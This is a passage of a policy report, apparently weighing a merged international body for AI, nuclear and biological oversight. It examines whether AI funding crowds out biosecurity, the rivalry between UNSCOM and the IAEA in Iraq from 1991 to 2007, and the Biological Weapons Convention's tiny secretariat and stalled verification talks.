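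On the 2026 figures as they stand, biosecurity funding rose by 130%, but its share fell from 16% to 13%. The fall in share may be an artefact, because the AI figure is a projection for the whole year and the biosecurity figure is not. If AI receives the projected $1 billion, biosecurity would need about $185 million by the end of December to keep its 16% share. If the $150 million for biosecurity covers the first eight months, the same rate of giving would produce $225 million for the year and raise its share to 18%.

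Earlier forecasts are a better test than the shares. In the spring, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026) forecast more than $100 million in biosecurity funding for the year. In March the chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but it roughly tripled. If that growth had taken money from biosecurity, biosecurity funding should have fallen short of its forecast, but it passed $150 million well before the year ended. The forecast was only a minimum, so funding may have exceeded expectations by less than these figures suggest.

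Biosecurity funding could grow because the whole budget was growing. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year, and biosecurity's share rose from roughly 4.5% to 6.5%. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, having previously committed $175 million to it. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), the organisation had also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant. Money was clearly less scarce than before, although the chief executive's letter still mentions "some zero-sum budget decisions".

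AI may be one reason for this. The letter predicts that the AI boom will produce a surge of new philanthropy, so without AI, biosecurity might have received a larger share of a smaller budget. A merged international body could not count on the same growth, because governments often hold their assessed contributions flat. AI oversight would then need new voluntary contributions, as nuclear security work did at the IAEA, or cuts to other programs.

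### A smaller fund that favours AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a much larger share of its money to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that the fund supported that year by their recent work. AI received 86% of the money, biosecurity about 7.5%, and other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, about 0.5%. These shares are midpoints between a low estimate, which excludes grants to organisations that worked on two causes, and a high estimate, which counts those grants in full. For biosecurity, the estimates range from $2.3 million to $2.9 million.

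The same author's rougher count for 2024 puts biosecurity funding at $591,000. Biosecurity funding therefore roughly quadrupled while AI funding doubled, which is the opposite of crowding out, but very few decisions produced the change. Two grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) make up the entire lower estimate: $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 to SecureBio, which works on detecting outbreaks and on testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. Without the SecureDNA grant, biosecurity's share would have been about 3%, much as it was in 2024.

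The choice of evaluators greatly affected how much biosecurity received. The fund divided twelve evaluators into a main group and two smaller groups concerned with fairness and freedom. The main group put 14.5% of the money it recommended into SecureDNA and SecureBio. The freedom group recommended almost as much money in total but gave them about 0.5%, and the fairness group gave them nothing. Some difference was to be expected because the groups had different purposes. But all nine evaluators who agreed to be named work or write mainly on AI, and biosecurity might have received far less if one or two people in the main group had been different. Governments that worry about AI crowding out biology in a merged body should therefore care who sits on its board as well as how it divides the budget.

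Nuclear risk and general preparedness seem to have done worse than biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports an impression, not based on a full analysis of earlier years, that SFF used to spread its money more widely and that nuclear work has lost ground to AI. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after catastrophes such as a nuclear war, received $113,000 in 2024, but SFF recommended only $30,000 for it in 2025, when the fund's total was rising. The drop fits that impression, but one small organisation can lose money for many reasons.

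The author also saw many earlier grantees switch to working mainly on AI. When an organisation switches, its old field loses its staff and experience, but a funder's accounts would record only growth in AI. Other losses are unrelated to AI. The MacArthur Foundation had long been one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons when it announced in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, that it would leave the field.

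### Money that fear of AI brings to biosecurity

Worry about AI motivates some of the new funding for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals listed viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest risks to humanity, and *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* (2026) added that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to obtain. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* gave a similar reason for starting a new training scheme.

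AI companies have also paid for biosecurity directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a research fund of over $10 million that includes biosecurity among its subjects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI has invested in two biodefence start-ups, Valthos (which raised $30 million) and Red Queen Bio (which raised $15 million). A software company probably would not have made these investments if biodefence had no connection to AI.

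The reasons funders give in public are weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy supported biosecurity for years before language models could discuss virology, and it would probably have continued without concerns about AI. Funders also tend to mention in calls for proposals whatever worries people most that year. AI probably explains part of the increase since 2024, but these documents don't show how much.

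Funding prompted by a particular threat tends to be spent on that threat. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year, and to nearly $8 billion by 2005. Much of the money was for anthrax. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that purchases of a single anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile for a decade. AI could similarly move money within biology from natural outbreaks to engineered viruses. A merged body's accounts would not show this shift if they had only one line for biosecurity.

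Funders drawn to biosecurity by fear of AI may also withdraw if that fear subsides. The non-profit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to producing viruses. Of those who could use AI models from 2025, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result would have given a funder who supported biosecurity only because of AI some reason to reconsider, but newer models are much more capable, so it may already be out of date.

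### Cuts to US biodefence that had other causes

Private grants are small compared with government spending. A rough estimate puts US government spending on biosecurity, broadly defined, at $24.3 billion in 2023, about 160 times what Coefficient Giving reported for biosecurity in the first part of 2026.

For the 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed large reductions:

- $361 million, or about 36%, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the development of vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks
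- $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products
- about $5.4 billion, roughly half the budget, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)
- $150 million from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and $46 million from the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme, both measured against the previous year's request

The administration's main stated reason for the cuts was to reduce federal spending. It also called some CDC programmes duplicative or unnecessary and accused the National Institutes of Health of wasteful spending and risky research. It did not say that AI needed the money. The same proposal spared AI research at the National Science Foundation while cutting the foundation's total budget by more than half, so AI had some protection that biology lacked. But that money was for advancing AI, and very little of it would have paid for oversight.

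Congress rejected almost all of these cuts. It left the CDC's budget intact and slightly increased the budgets of BARDA, Project BioShield and the National Institutes of Health. An estimate of losses based on the proposal would therefore include cuts that never happened.

Biosecurity did lose a large sum outside the budget process in August 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of BARDA projects to develop mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. He said that such vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. The sum is about twice what Coefficient Giving reported committing to biosecurity from 2024 to the summer of 2026. His decision about one vaccine technology therefore took more money from biosecurity than private funders' enthusiasm for AI could plausibly have taken.

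### Why a board's time is scarcer than its money

Research on policy attention suggests that leaders' time is harder to expand than a budget. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that a government can handle many subjects at once by delegating them to specialists, but its leaders must take up contested questions more or less one at a time. Subjects they neglect drift until a crisis forces them back onto the agenda.

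Will Jennings and colleagues found a similar limit in national governments. Their paper, *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas* (2011), compared the United States and several European countries since the Second World War. When defence, foreign affairs and the economy took up more of a government's agenda, it dealt with a narrower range of other subjects.

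An international board probably has even less time to spare. Its members can double its budget with one vote, but to double its meeting time from, say, 20 days a year, they would have to take diplomats away from other work. Delegates also need instructions from their governments on contested points, so a hard question about AI would occupy officials at home as well.

Coefficient Giving reports the same imbalance, with staff time rather than money as the main limit on its work. It has dealt with this partly by delegating. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Biosecurity also has its own director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, under the president, Emily Oehlsen, who oversees both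 causes. This arrangement may be why biosecurity could grow while the leadership was preoccupied with AI. Governments would find it harder to copy, because few would let an official in Vienna or Geneva decide alone on what they regard as a matter of national security.

There are signs that AI preoccupies the funder's leaders. Every individual grant that Oehlsen's 2026 update describes is for AI, and the largest, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, roughly equals the biosecurity total for the year to date. The chief executive acknowledged that his letter focused heavily on AI. But organisations tend to write about what is new, so public letters are a poor guide to how leaders spend their time.

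An American rule on synthetic DNA shows that AI can also draw officials' attention to biology, but that attention may not be enough. In 2024 the government required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. An executive order in May 2025 set a 90-day deadline for replacing the rule. That July, the administration proposed mandatory screening in its AI Action Plan, one of its most prominent policies. By February 2026 officials had still not issued the replacement, and senators were trying to settle the matter through legislation.

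### What the figures support

These funders' accounts do not support the fear that AI takes money from biosecurity, at least while budgets are growing. They fit two narrower concerns better, though the evidence for both is thin: AI seems to take up a growing share of leaders' attention, and it may displace subjects such as nuclear winter that have neither a strong link to AI nor a team of their own.

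A year in which a funder's total grants shrank would be a much better test, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had one in 2024. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totaling about $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, of which $4.1 million was for AI hardware. If biosecurity grants fell much more than AI grants between those years, that would be the first real sign that AI was taking money from biosecurity. Checking this would only require sorting the 2023 grants by cause.

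Measuring whether AI takes attention from biosecurity would require records that funders rarely publish, such as the hours senior staff spend on each cause, how long biosecurity and AI applicants each wait for a decision, and how many good biosecurity proposals the funder turned down because nobody had time to investigate them. Comparing these records with those of a funder that supports only biosecurity would show whether any delay came from the funder also supporting AI or from a general shortage of biosecurity specialists.

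## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2007: two inspectorates for one task

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN came closer than it ever has to running a single inspectorate for several kinds of weapon. A new commission searched Iraq for biological weapons, chemical weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. A combined inspectorate and a specialised one therefore faced the same opponent. Several of the people who ran them later gave long interviews, and they disagree about how much the rivalry between the two bodies mattered.

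### How the Security Council divided the work

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any nuclear weapons work, and in return the Council would lift its embargo on Iraqi oil. The resolution assigned the nuclear part of this disarmament to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and the rest to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was also to help Blix. Only UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, could choose undeclared sites for inspection, including nuclear ones.

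The IAEA was almost left out of the Iraq inspections. David Kay, an American official at the agency who led some of its first inspections there, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that the original draft omitted the agency and France insisted on including it. The compromise gave the job to the Director General personally, because Iraq almost always had a seat on the agency's board. Thomas Pickering, then US ambassador to the UN, gave a different reason in Yale-UN Oral History's *Thomas Pickering* (2000). He said the agency's ordinary agreements normally let it visit only sites a state had declared, and the drafters wanted to keep the much wider powers they were creating for Iraq separate from those limits. Kay's reason would apply to any merged body, because states on its board would also be subject to its inspections. In Iraq, the Council solved this problem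 only by bypassing the board.

The agency had also just failed badly. Before the war its inspectors had visited Iraq's declared reactors a couple of times a year and given the country high marks, according to Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998). Meanwhile, Iraq was building a uranium enrichment industry at other sites. Blix said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Hans Blix* (2000) that his staff thought Iraq could have had a weapon within another year.

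UNSCOM had no such record to live down, but it started with only four people: Ekéus, his American deputy Robert Gallucci, one official and a secretary. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), Gallucci says UN officials wanted to house the commission five or six blocks from headquarters and refused to give it a lawyer. Pickering attributed this partly to jealousy. The IAEA drew most of its experts from its own staff, but UNSCOM had to borrow them from governments, and this dependence later helped to destroy the commission.

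### The search for the calutrons

The first nuclear inspection, in May 1991, followed the agency's usual methods and, by Kay's account, found nothing. American analysts then saw in satellite photographs that the Iraqis had buried large objects near their main nuclear research centre before the inspectors arrived, and were digging them up as the inspectors left.

Kay first went to Iraq in June, as one of the two leaders of a second team. Blix required inspectors to give the Iraqis at least 24 hours' notice of each visit, and for several days the Iraqis used the time to move the equipment or found reasons to refuse entry. When Blix recalled the other leader and about half the team, Kay stopped giving proper notice. He told his escorts that the team would drive "toward" a base it had already visited, then turned off at a different one. The commander would not let him in but allowed three inspectors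 to climb a water tower, from which they saw lorries leaving by a back exit. Other inspectors chased the convoy and photographed it, although Iraqi guards fired shots. The lorries were carrying calutrons, large magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s.

This discovery depended on both organisations. Kay worked for the IAEA, but Ekéus had authorised the site visits, and the intelligence came from governments supporting UNSCOM. When shots were fired, Kay telephoned Ekéus in New York, because Ekéus could go straight to the Security Council. Back in Vienna, some of the agency's regular inspectors told Kay he should not have carried out the inspection and had put their lives in danger, since other countries might now expect surprise visits. Kay thought he would have lost his job if he had found nothing.

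### Disputes over style, secrets and sites

Ekéus thought the IAEA treated Iraq as innocent until proven guilty, and that the ceasefire terms required the opposite. Blix still disagreed three decades later. In Intellect Interviews' *The Search for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), he described UNSCOM's inspections as sometimes humiliating and militaristic, and said Ekéus saw inspections as a continuation of the war, while Blix himself saw them as the beginning of peace. The two men were Swedish diplomats and old friends, but this helped less than their colleagues had hoped. Kay and Gallucci once asked them to stop speaking Swedish together because their conversations went better in English.

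The worst argument Gallucci describes was about plutonium. Iraqi officials admitted to Kay's team that they had secretly made fuel elements, irradiated them in a reactor under IAEA safeguards and extracted a few grams of plutonium. The agency had been inspecting that reactor, whereas it had no right to visit the sites where the calutrons had been. Kay faxed the news to both Vienna and New York. Gallucci telephoned the head of the IAEA's Iraq team on a Friday to ask what the agency would do, and was told that it would probably do nothing. He gave the agency until Monday morning. It did not act, so he passed a note to the UN Secretary-General, who told the Security Council. The agency was furious and insisted that reports from the field go through Vienna in future. Kay says he also received an order to stop copying New York, which he ignored.

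Only Gallucci's account of the telephone call is on record, and the agency might have reported the plutonium eventually. But it had an obvious motive to play the matter down, and the Council heard about it that day because a second organisation, under a different head, had the same fax. In a merged body, both copies would have gone to one director, who would have been responsible for the failure.

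The two sides also quarrelled over intelligence. American briefers flew to New York first and then to Vienna, and Blix and his colleagues suspected Ekéus of arranging for them to be told less. Kay thought the reasons were mostly practical, because there were few briefers and they could not send satellite images electronically. He believed that the IAEA did receive less later, once governments had come to see it as the less determined of the two inspectorates, but he had left by early 1992, so his account of that period is second-hand. If he was right, the rivalry deprived the IAEA of information it needed.

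The choice of sites caused less trouble over time. IAEA analysts asked Ekéus to designate sites they suspected, and he normally agreed unless a visit might reveal another UNSCOM operation. He thought it very important that one person make these decisions. The UN Security Council evidently agreed, because its long-term monitoring plan, adopted in October 1991, left the choice of additional sites with UNSCOM. The two bodies shared aircraft and an office in Baghdad, and later sent joint teams to factories that could have served several weapons programmes. This partial consolidation worked well without a common board.

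Blix told Yale-UN Oral History that some friction was inevitable but that it had never made the operation less effective. Gallucci said that dealing with the IAEA gave him some of the worst periods of his 21 years in government. But even he did not name a weapon or site that the inspectors missed because of these disputes.

### How the IAEA kept the nuclear file

UNSCOM's early successes led some people to think it should do everything. Ekéus reported talk of sharply limiting the IAEA's responsibilities and building an alternative institution. Blix remembered individuals, but never a government, proposing "one verification system for everything" inside the UN. He objected that a new inspectorate in New York would duplicate the work of about 600 people already in Vienna and several hundred in The Hague, where the chemical weapons organisation has its headquarters.

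This was a defence of turf, and Ekéus guessed that Blix's need to protect the IAEA's future explained much of his behaviour in 1991. But the argument about duplication was reasonable, and Blix still held it in May 2000, when he had left the agency and headed UNSCOM's successor, which might have gained from such a merger.

Blix kept the nuclear file at the IAEA mainly by changing the agency. He set up an "action team" for Iraq, separate from the ordinary inspectors, with much wider rights. Gallucci, who had been one of his harshest critics, thought that Blix had changed his approach within about six weeks and that after six months the IAEA was "something entirely different". Blix also began reporting to the Security Council about once a year, partly so that its members would regard the agency in Vienna as their own.

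The reforms went beyond Iraq. Blix told his board in 1991 that inspectors needed better access to sites and information, and he immediately made the changes that did not require states' consent. The rest went into a model agreement that the board approved in 1997, though only thirty or forty states had accepted it by 2000. In *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (Onderco, 2016), he confirmed that the experience of Iraq had led to these reforms. Competition from UNSCOM probably made the agency move faster, but the discovery of Iraq's secret programme also helped by persuading governments to accept inspections they would have refused before.

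### What each body found and missed

Kay thought that by mid-1992 inspectors had learned most of what there was to learn about the nuclear programme. In autumn 1997 the IAEA reported that it understood the programme from beginning to end and that Iraq had no significant nuclear infrastructure left. It added that no inspection could rule out hidden documents or small components.

UNSCOM took much longer to uncover the biological programme. Inspectors took samples around al-Hakam, the main production site, in 1991 and found nothing. When they retested the samples in 1993 and 1994 with new DNA methods, they found traces of anthrax, according to Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000). In mid-1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported that Iraq still would not discuss the outstanding biological questions with its specialists. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's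 weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had run a full offensive programme, which UNSCOM said confirmed what its analysts had long believed. The inspectors had al-Hakam blown up in 1996.

UNSCOM covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, and there is only a little evidence that the other two crowded out biology. A chronology by CBW Events describes a team that visited 30 biological sites in 1994, and notes that UNSCOM had never been to many of the facilities on Iraq's list, three years after it started work. But most of these were ordinary laboratories and factories that needed a first visit for long-term monitoring, and there are better explanations for the delay. *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, calls the programme the most covert of all and much smaller than the chemical and missile programmes. Nuclear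 work is also easier to detect because radioactive material leaves traces that instruments can find, and Blix thought this made it easier to search for than biological or chemical weapons.

The IAEA, which was responsible only for the nuclear hazard, also did not learn of an important Iraqi plan until after Kamel's defection in 1995. During the Kuwait crisis of 1990, Iraq had planned to seize the uranium under the agency's safeguards and make at least one bomb from it. Giving a hazard its own inspectorate evidently did not guarantee that inspectors would discover what a government was determined to hide.

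### The end of UNSCOM, 1997 to 1999

During Ekéus's last two years, UNSCOM concentrated on the way Iraq concealed things. Iraqi convoys moved documents and equipment from place to place ahead of the inspectors, and senior officers sat in on interviews and corrected the scientists' answers. UNSCOM used reconnaissance aircraft, foreign intelligence and its own listening devices in response. Ekéus spent much of his time travelling to keep the Security Council's members together, often following Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, from one capital to the next. He left in 1997, and the Australian diplomat Richard Butler replaced him. Confrontations then became more frequent:

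- In February 1998, Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad to settle a dispute over access to presidential palaces.
- In August, Iraq suspended cooperation with new inspections by both UNSCOM and the IAEA. At the end of October it stopped all work with UNSCOM, but backed down two weeks later under threat of bombing.
- In mid-December, Butler reported that Iraq had not given UNSCOM full cooperation. The IAEA reported at almost the same moment that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed.
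- On 16 December, Butler withdrew his inspectors. The IAEA's left as well, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq did not let UNSCOM return.

Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The *Washington Post*'s story of 2 March, as the Institute for Public Accuracy quotes it, relied on government employees and documents describing a classified operation. Ekéus said that the eavesdropping he had authorised was multinational and meant to counter Iraqi surveillance of the inspectors. He did not know whether anyone had later turned it into an American operation, but thought that doing so would have been "stupid beyond belief". Blix also treated the reports as allegations, but thought that, true or not, they had together with UNSCOM's close work with Israeli intelligence discredited UNSCOM with many members of the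 Council.

That December, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekéus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the British government had forced the change despite American doubts. He attributed UNSCOM's failure to the loss of political support, and a Washington Institute analysis had reached the same conclusion in 2000.

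UNSCOM was a single point of failure. The disputes of 1998 were about access to palaces, concealment, and the nationality and conduct of inspectors, and had little to do with whether a vaccine factory or a missile workshop should be monitored. Yet when UNSCOM lost its access, inspections for biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles all stopped for almost four years.

The IAEA suffered less than UNSCOM, but being separate did not fully protect it. Iraq suspended cooperation with the agency in August 1998, although Blix has said that Iraq never stopped its inspectors. The agency also relied on UNSCOM's aircraft and Baghdad office, and its inspectors could not safely stay in Iraq when bombing was about to begin. Its reputation was much better than UNSCOM's, mainly because most of its inspectors were its own employees, although Iraq's supporters had accused some of them, including Kay,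 of spying too.

### Nuclear checks from 2000

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long before the war, so it was separately obliged to let the IAEA check its declared nuclear material. The agency had treated these routine checks as part of the Security Council's much more intrusive inspections while those were under way. After 1998 it asked to resume the routine checks, and Iraq agreed. Inspectors returned in January 2000, though Blix remembered it as shortly before Christmas, and came back once a year until full inspections resumed.

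IAEA inspectors counted the uranium still stored near Baghdad and found that none was missing. The agency had shipped Iraq's highly enriched fuel to Russia by 1994. The remaining material was natural, depleted or only slightly enriched, so Iraq could not have made a bomb from it without a large enrichment plant. The agency acknowledged that it could vouch only for what it had seen and could not carry out its duties under resolution 687.

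The second legal basis therefore preserved some nuclear checks, but they were very limited. They were the same kind of inspections that had missed the whole secret programme before 1991. When an interviewer asked Kay whether the IAEA could keep up a permanent monitoring system on its own, he said it could not keep up an effective one. He compared such a system to the Allied inspectors in Germany between the wars who went only where the Germans allowed. Still, there were no such checks for chemical or biological weapons, because Iraq had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. If the Council had given the nuclear file to UNSCOM in 1991 and the IAEA had closed its safeguards office for Iraq, there might have been no nuclear checks either.

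### UNMOVIC and the two verdicts of 2003

Annan first proposed Ekéus as head of UNMOVIC. The United States strongly supported him, but the Security Council did not approve the choice and settled on Blix, as Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) explains. Blix took over in March 2000 and tried to remove the weaknesses that had made UNSCOM vulnerable. The UN paid his inspectors instead of their governments, he set strict rules for handling intelligence, and UNMOVIC received 0.8% of the money from Iraq's supervised oil sales, so it did not have to ask for contributions. These changes did not get UNMOVIC into Iraq, which agreed to admit inspectors only in September 2002, under threat of invasion. Inspections began that November.

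The IAEA's inspectors returned at the same time. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix was less conclusive about the other weapons. UNMOVIC had just sorted the unresolved questions into 29 groups. Many concerned quantities that Iraq had declared in the 1990s and that UNSCOM (1999) had not always been able to verify. Blix said he needed months to resolve the main questions.

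It probably helped that two people reported separately. ElBaradei could give an almost unqualified answer on nuclear weapons, the subject that worried the public most, without having to combine it with the uncertainty about anthrax and nerve gas. A merged inspectorate could have done the same if its rules had required a separate finding on each hazard, and UNMOVIC did report on each kind of weapon separately. But every government was asking whether Iraq had disarmed, and an honest director of a merged inspectorate would have had to answer that, for all the weapons together, he did not yet know.

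It made no difference to the outcome, because the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. According to UNA-UK, UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated almost everything years before.

### Whether the rivalry was worth its cost

The two bodies were not really substitutes for each other. The IAEA could not look for anthrax when UNSCOM collapsed, and UNSCOM had only a small group of nuclear specialists. Keeping them separate limited the damage that a dispute with one did to the other. It also let each see what the other was doing where their work overlapped, which is how the Council learned about the plutonium.

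Having two inspectorates also had drawbacks. The IAEA in Vienna and UNSCOM in New York distrusted each other for months, their leaders spent time on questions of status, the two bodies drew up separate plans for long-term monitoring, and some intelligence perhaps never reached the IAEA. These problems were modest, and they were worst in 1991, before the IAEA changed its methods. When UNSCOM collapsed, four years of inspections were lost. On this record, separate mandates with shared aircraft, joint teams and a right to see each other's reports worked better than a full merger probably would have.

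But Iraq was an unusual case. It had just lost a war, the Security Council could impose inspections without its consent, and an oil embargo gave it a reason to cooperate. Few governments would accept one intrusive inspectorate for AI, nuclear technology and biology, let alone two that competed to be thorough.

### Closing UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC continued for four years after the invasion but never returned to Iraq. Its staff studied satellite images, trained inspectors and wrote a long history of Iraq's weapons programmes. It also kept a list of several hundred trained experts it could call on, including biologists. No other international body had such a list. Some governments and arms control specialists wanted to make UNMOVIC a permanent inspectorate for any country. In 2006 an independent commission led by Blix recommended a smaller technical unit that would advise the Security Council and organise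 inspections when needed. This was consistent with his earlier objection to a single system, since the unit would not have taken over the existing agencies' work.

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council voted by 14 to none, with Russia abstaining, to end both UNMOVIC's mandate and the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq. The new Iraqi government wanted this, partly because its oil money was paying for inspectors who were no longer carrying out inspections. Russia complained that the Council had never formally established that Iraq was disarmed. There is little sign that the IAEA or the chemical weapons organisation blocked the idea of a permanent inspection body. A simpler explanation is that UNMOVIC's legal authority and budget both depended on one country, and no group of states was willing to replace them.

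The IAEA continued to inspect Iraq's nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, which brought it under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Nobody took over the inspections for biological weapons or missiles.

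## The Biological Weapons Convention: unanimity and a very small secretariat

The Biological Weapons Convention would have been the natural choice to take over UNMOVIC's biological inspections, but it had no inspectorate. Talks to create one had collapsed in 2001. The convention's members, now 189 states, decide by consensus, and in the 25 years since those talks they have not agreed on any way to check whether a member is secretly making biological weapons.

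### The verification talks that ended in 2001

Members decided in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. The protocol would have made states declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another state suspected a breach. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. That July the US delegation said it could not support the draft, even with changes. The delegation argued that the checks would do little to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

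Under the consensus rule, one refusal was enough to stop the group's work. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that the group could otherwise have continued, as several delegations wanted. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and members suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing outright. When they met again, they settled for annual discussions.

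The unanimity rule was only part of the reason the protocol failed. Under majority voting, other states could have adopted it, but they could not have made the United States join, and without access to the world's largest biotechnology industry, inspectors would have had much less to inspect. Several other governments also had doubts about the draft, but they no longer had to defend those doubts once the United States had rejected it. The protocol's supporters could have negotiated a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban had done a few years earlier. They did not try, which suggests that their commitment was limited.

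### An office of four

In 2006 members gave the convention its first permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit. Three of its officials served the BWC Meeting of Experts (2007), and the 2022 review conference raised the number of posts to four. The unit organises meetings, runs a database of offers of help, and collects the declarations that members are supposed to make each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. As of September 2025, the convention had 189 members, and the most declarations submitted in one year was 113.

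The unit sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the convention's members fund it entirely, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is not a separate organisation, and members have had to renew its mandate at every review conference since they created it. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officials and an intern, so somebody was probably paying for an extra post. That month the intern edited the negotiating text on screen while delegates argued over it.

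In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) costs about €82 million a year, according to a US estimate in CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). The figures in the table come from different years, but this hardly matters because the gaps between them are so large.

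| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Implementation Support Unit | 4 posts | about $1.4 million, for the whole convention | A unit inside a UN office, with a mandate that members must renew |
| OPCW | about 500 | about €82 million | An independent organisation that the Chemical Weapons Convention created |
| IAEA | about 2,500 | over €400 million, plus voluntary contributions | An independent organisation with its own statute and board |

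Members often pay their dues late, and UNODA regularly posts statements of who has paid on its *Latest Information* page. The Working Capital Fund, a reserve that members set up in 2018, has eased the problem without solving it. The IAEA and the OPCW have late payers too, but a large agency can usually get through a bad year by delaying purchases and leaving posts empty, whereas losing one salary would cut the biological unit's staff by a quarter. A merged body with a common reserve would protect the unit from this, but a government that withheld its dues in anger over nuclear inspections would then also be withholding money from biological work.

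### Seven subjects in one report

The review conference of December 2022 broke a long deadlock by creating a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to every member. It gave the group 60 days of meetings over four years and seven subjects:

- international cooperation and assistance, including access to biology for peaceful purposes
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
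- compliance and verification
- national implementation, which means members' own laws and controls
- assistance, response and preparedness in case of a biological attack
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The group was also to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to give members scientific advice and one to organise cooperation and assistance. It had to put all its conclusions into one report and adopt it by consensus, if possible before the end of 2025.

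It missed that date. When the December 2025 session closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had formally agreed on about half the text. By the end of an extra session in February 2026, members had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75% of it. The chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that the rest might be the hardest.

At the start of the August session, delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and Meyer sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to negotiate seriously. They made more progress after splitting into small groups. By the end of the week, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Five days of negotiation remained before the review conference in 2027. The open questions included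 sanctions and export controls, whether the new bodies would themselves need consensus, and how much the annual meeting of members could decide.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December, "the whole process risks imploding". He said members would not repeat the exercise, so they would be back where they were in 2021.

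The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with no agreed report and was to run until 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to reach consensus that week, and said that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain.

Even complete success would not bring inspections soon. The draft proposes another working group, on compliance and verification, which would meet for about 20 days a year after the 2027 conference. Members would consider its results at the next conference, in 2032, and serious negotiations might begin after that. Those negotiations would resume, more than thirty years later, roughly the work that the Ad Hoc Group had nearly finished.

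### How a dispute over exports can hold up scientific advice

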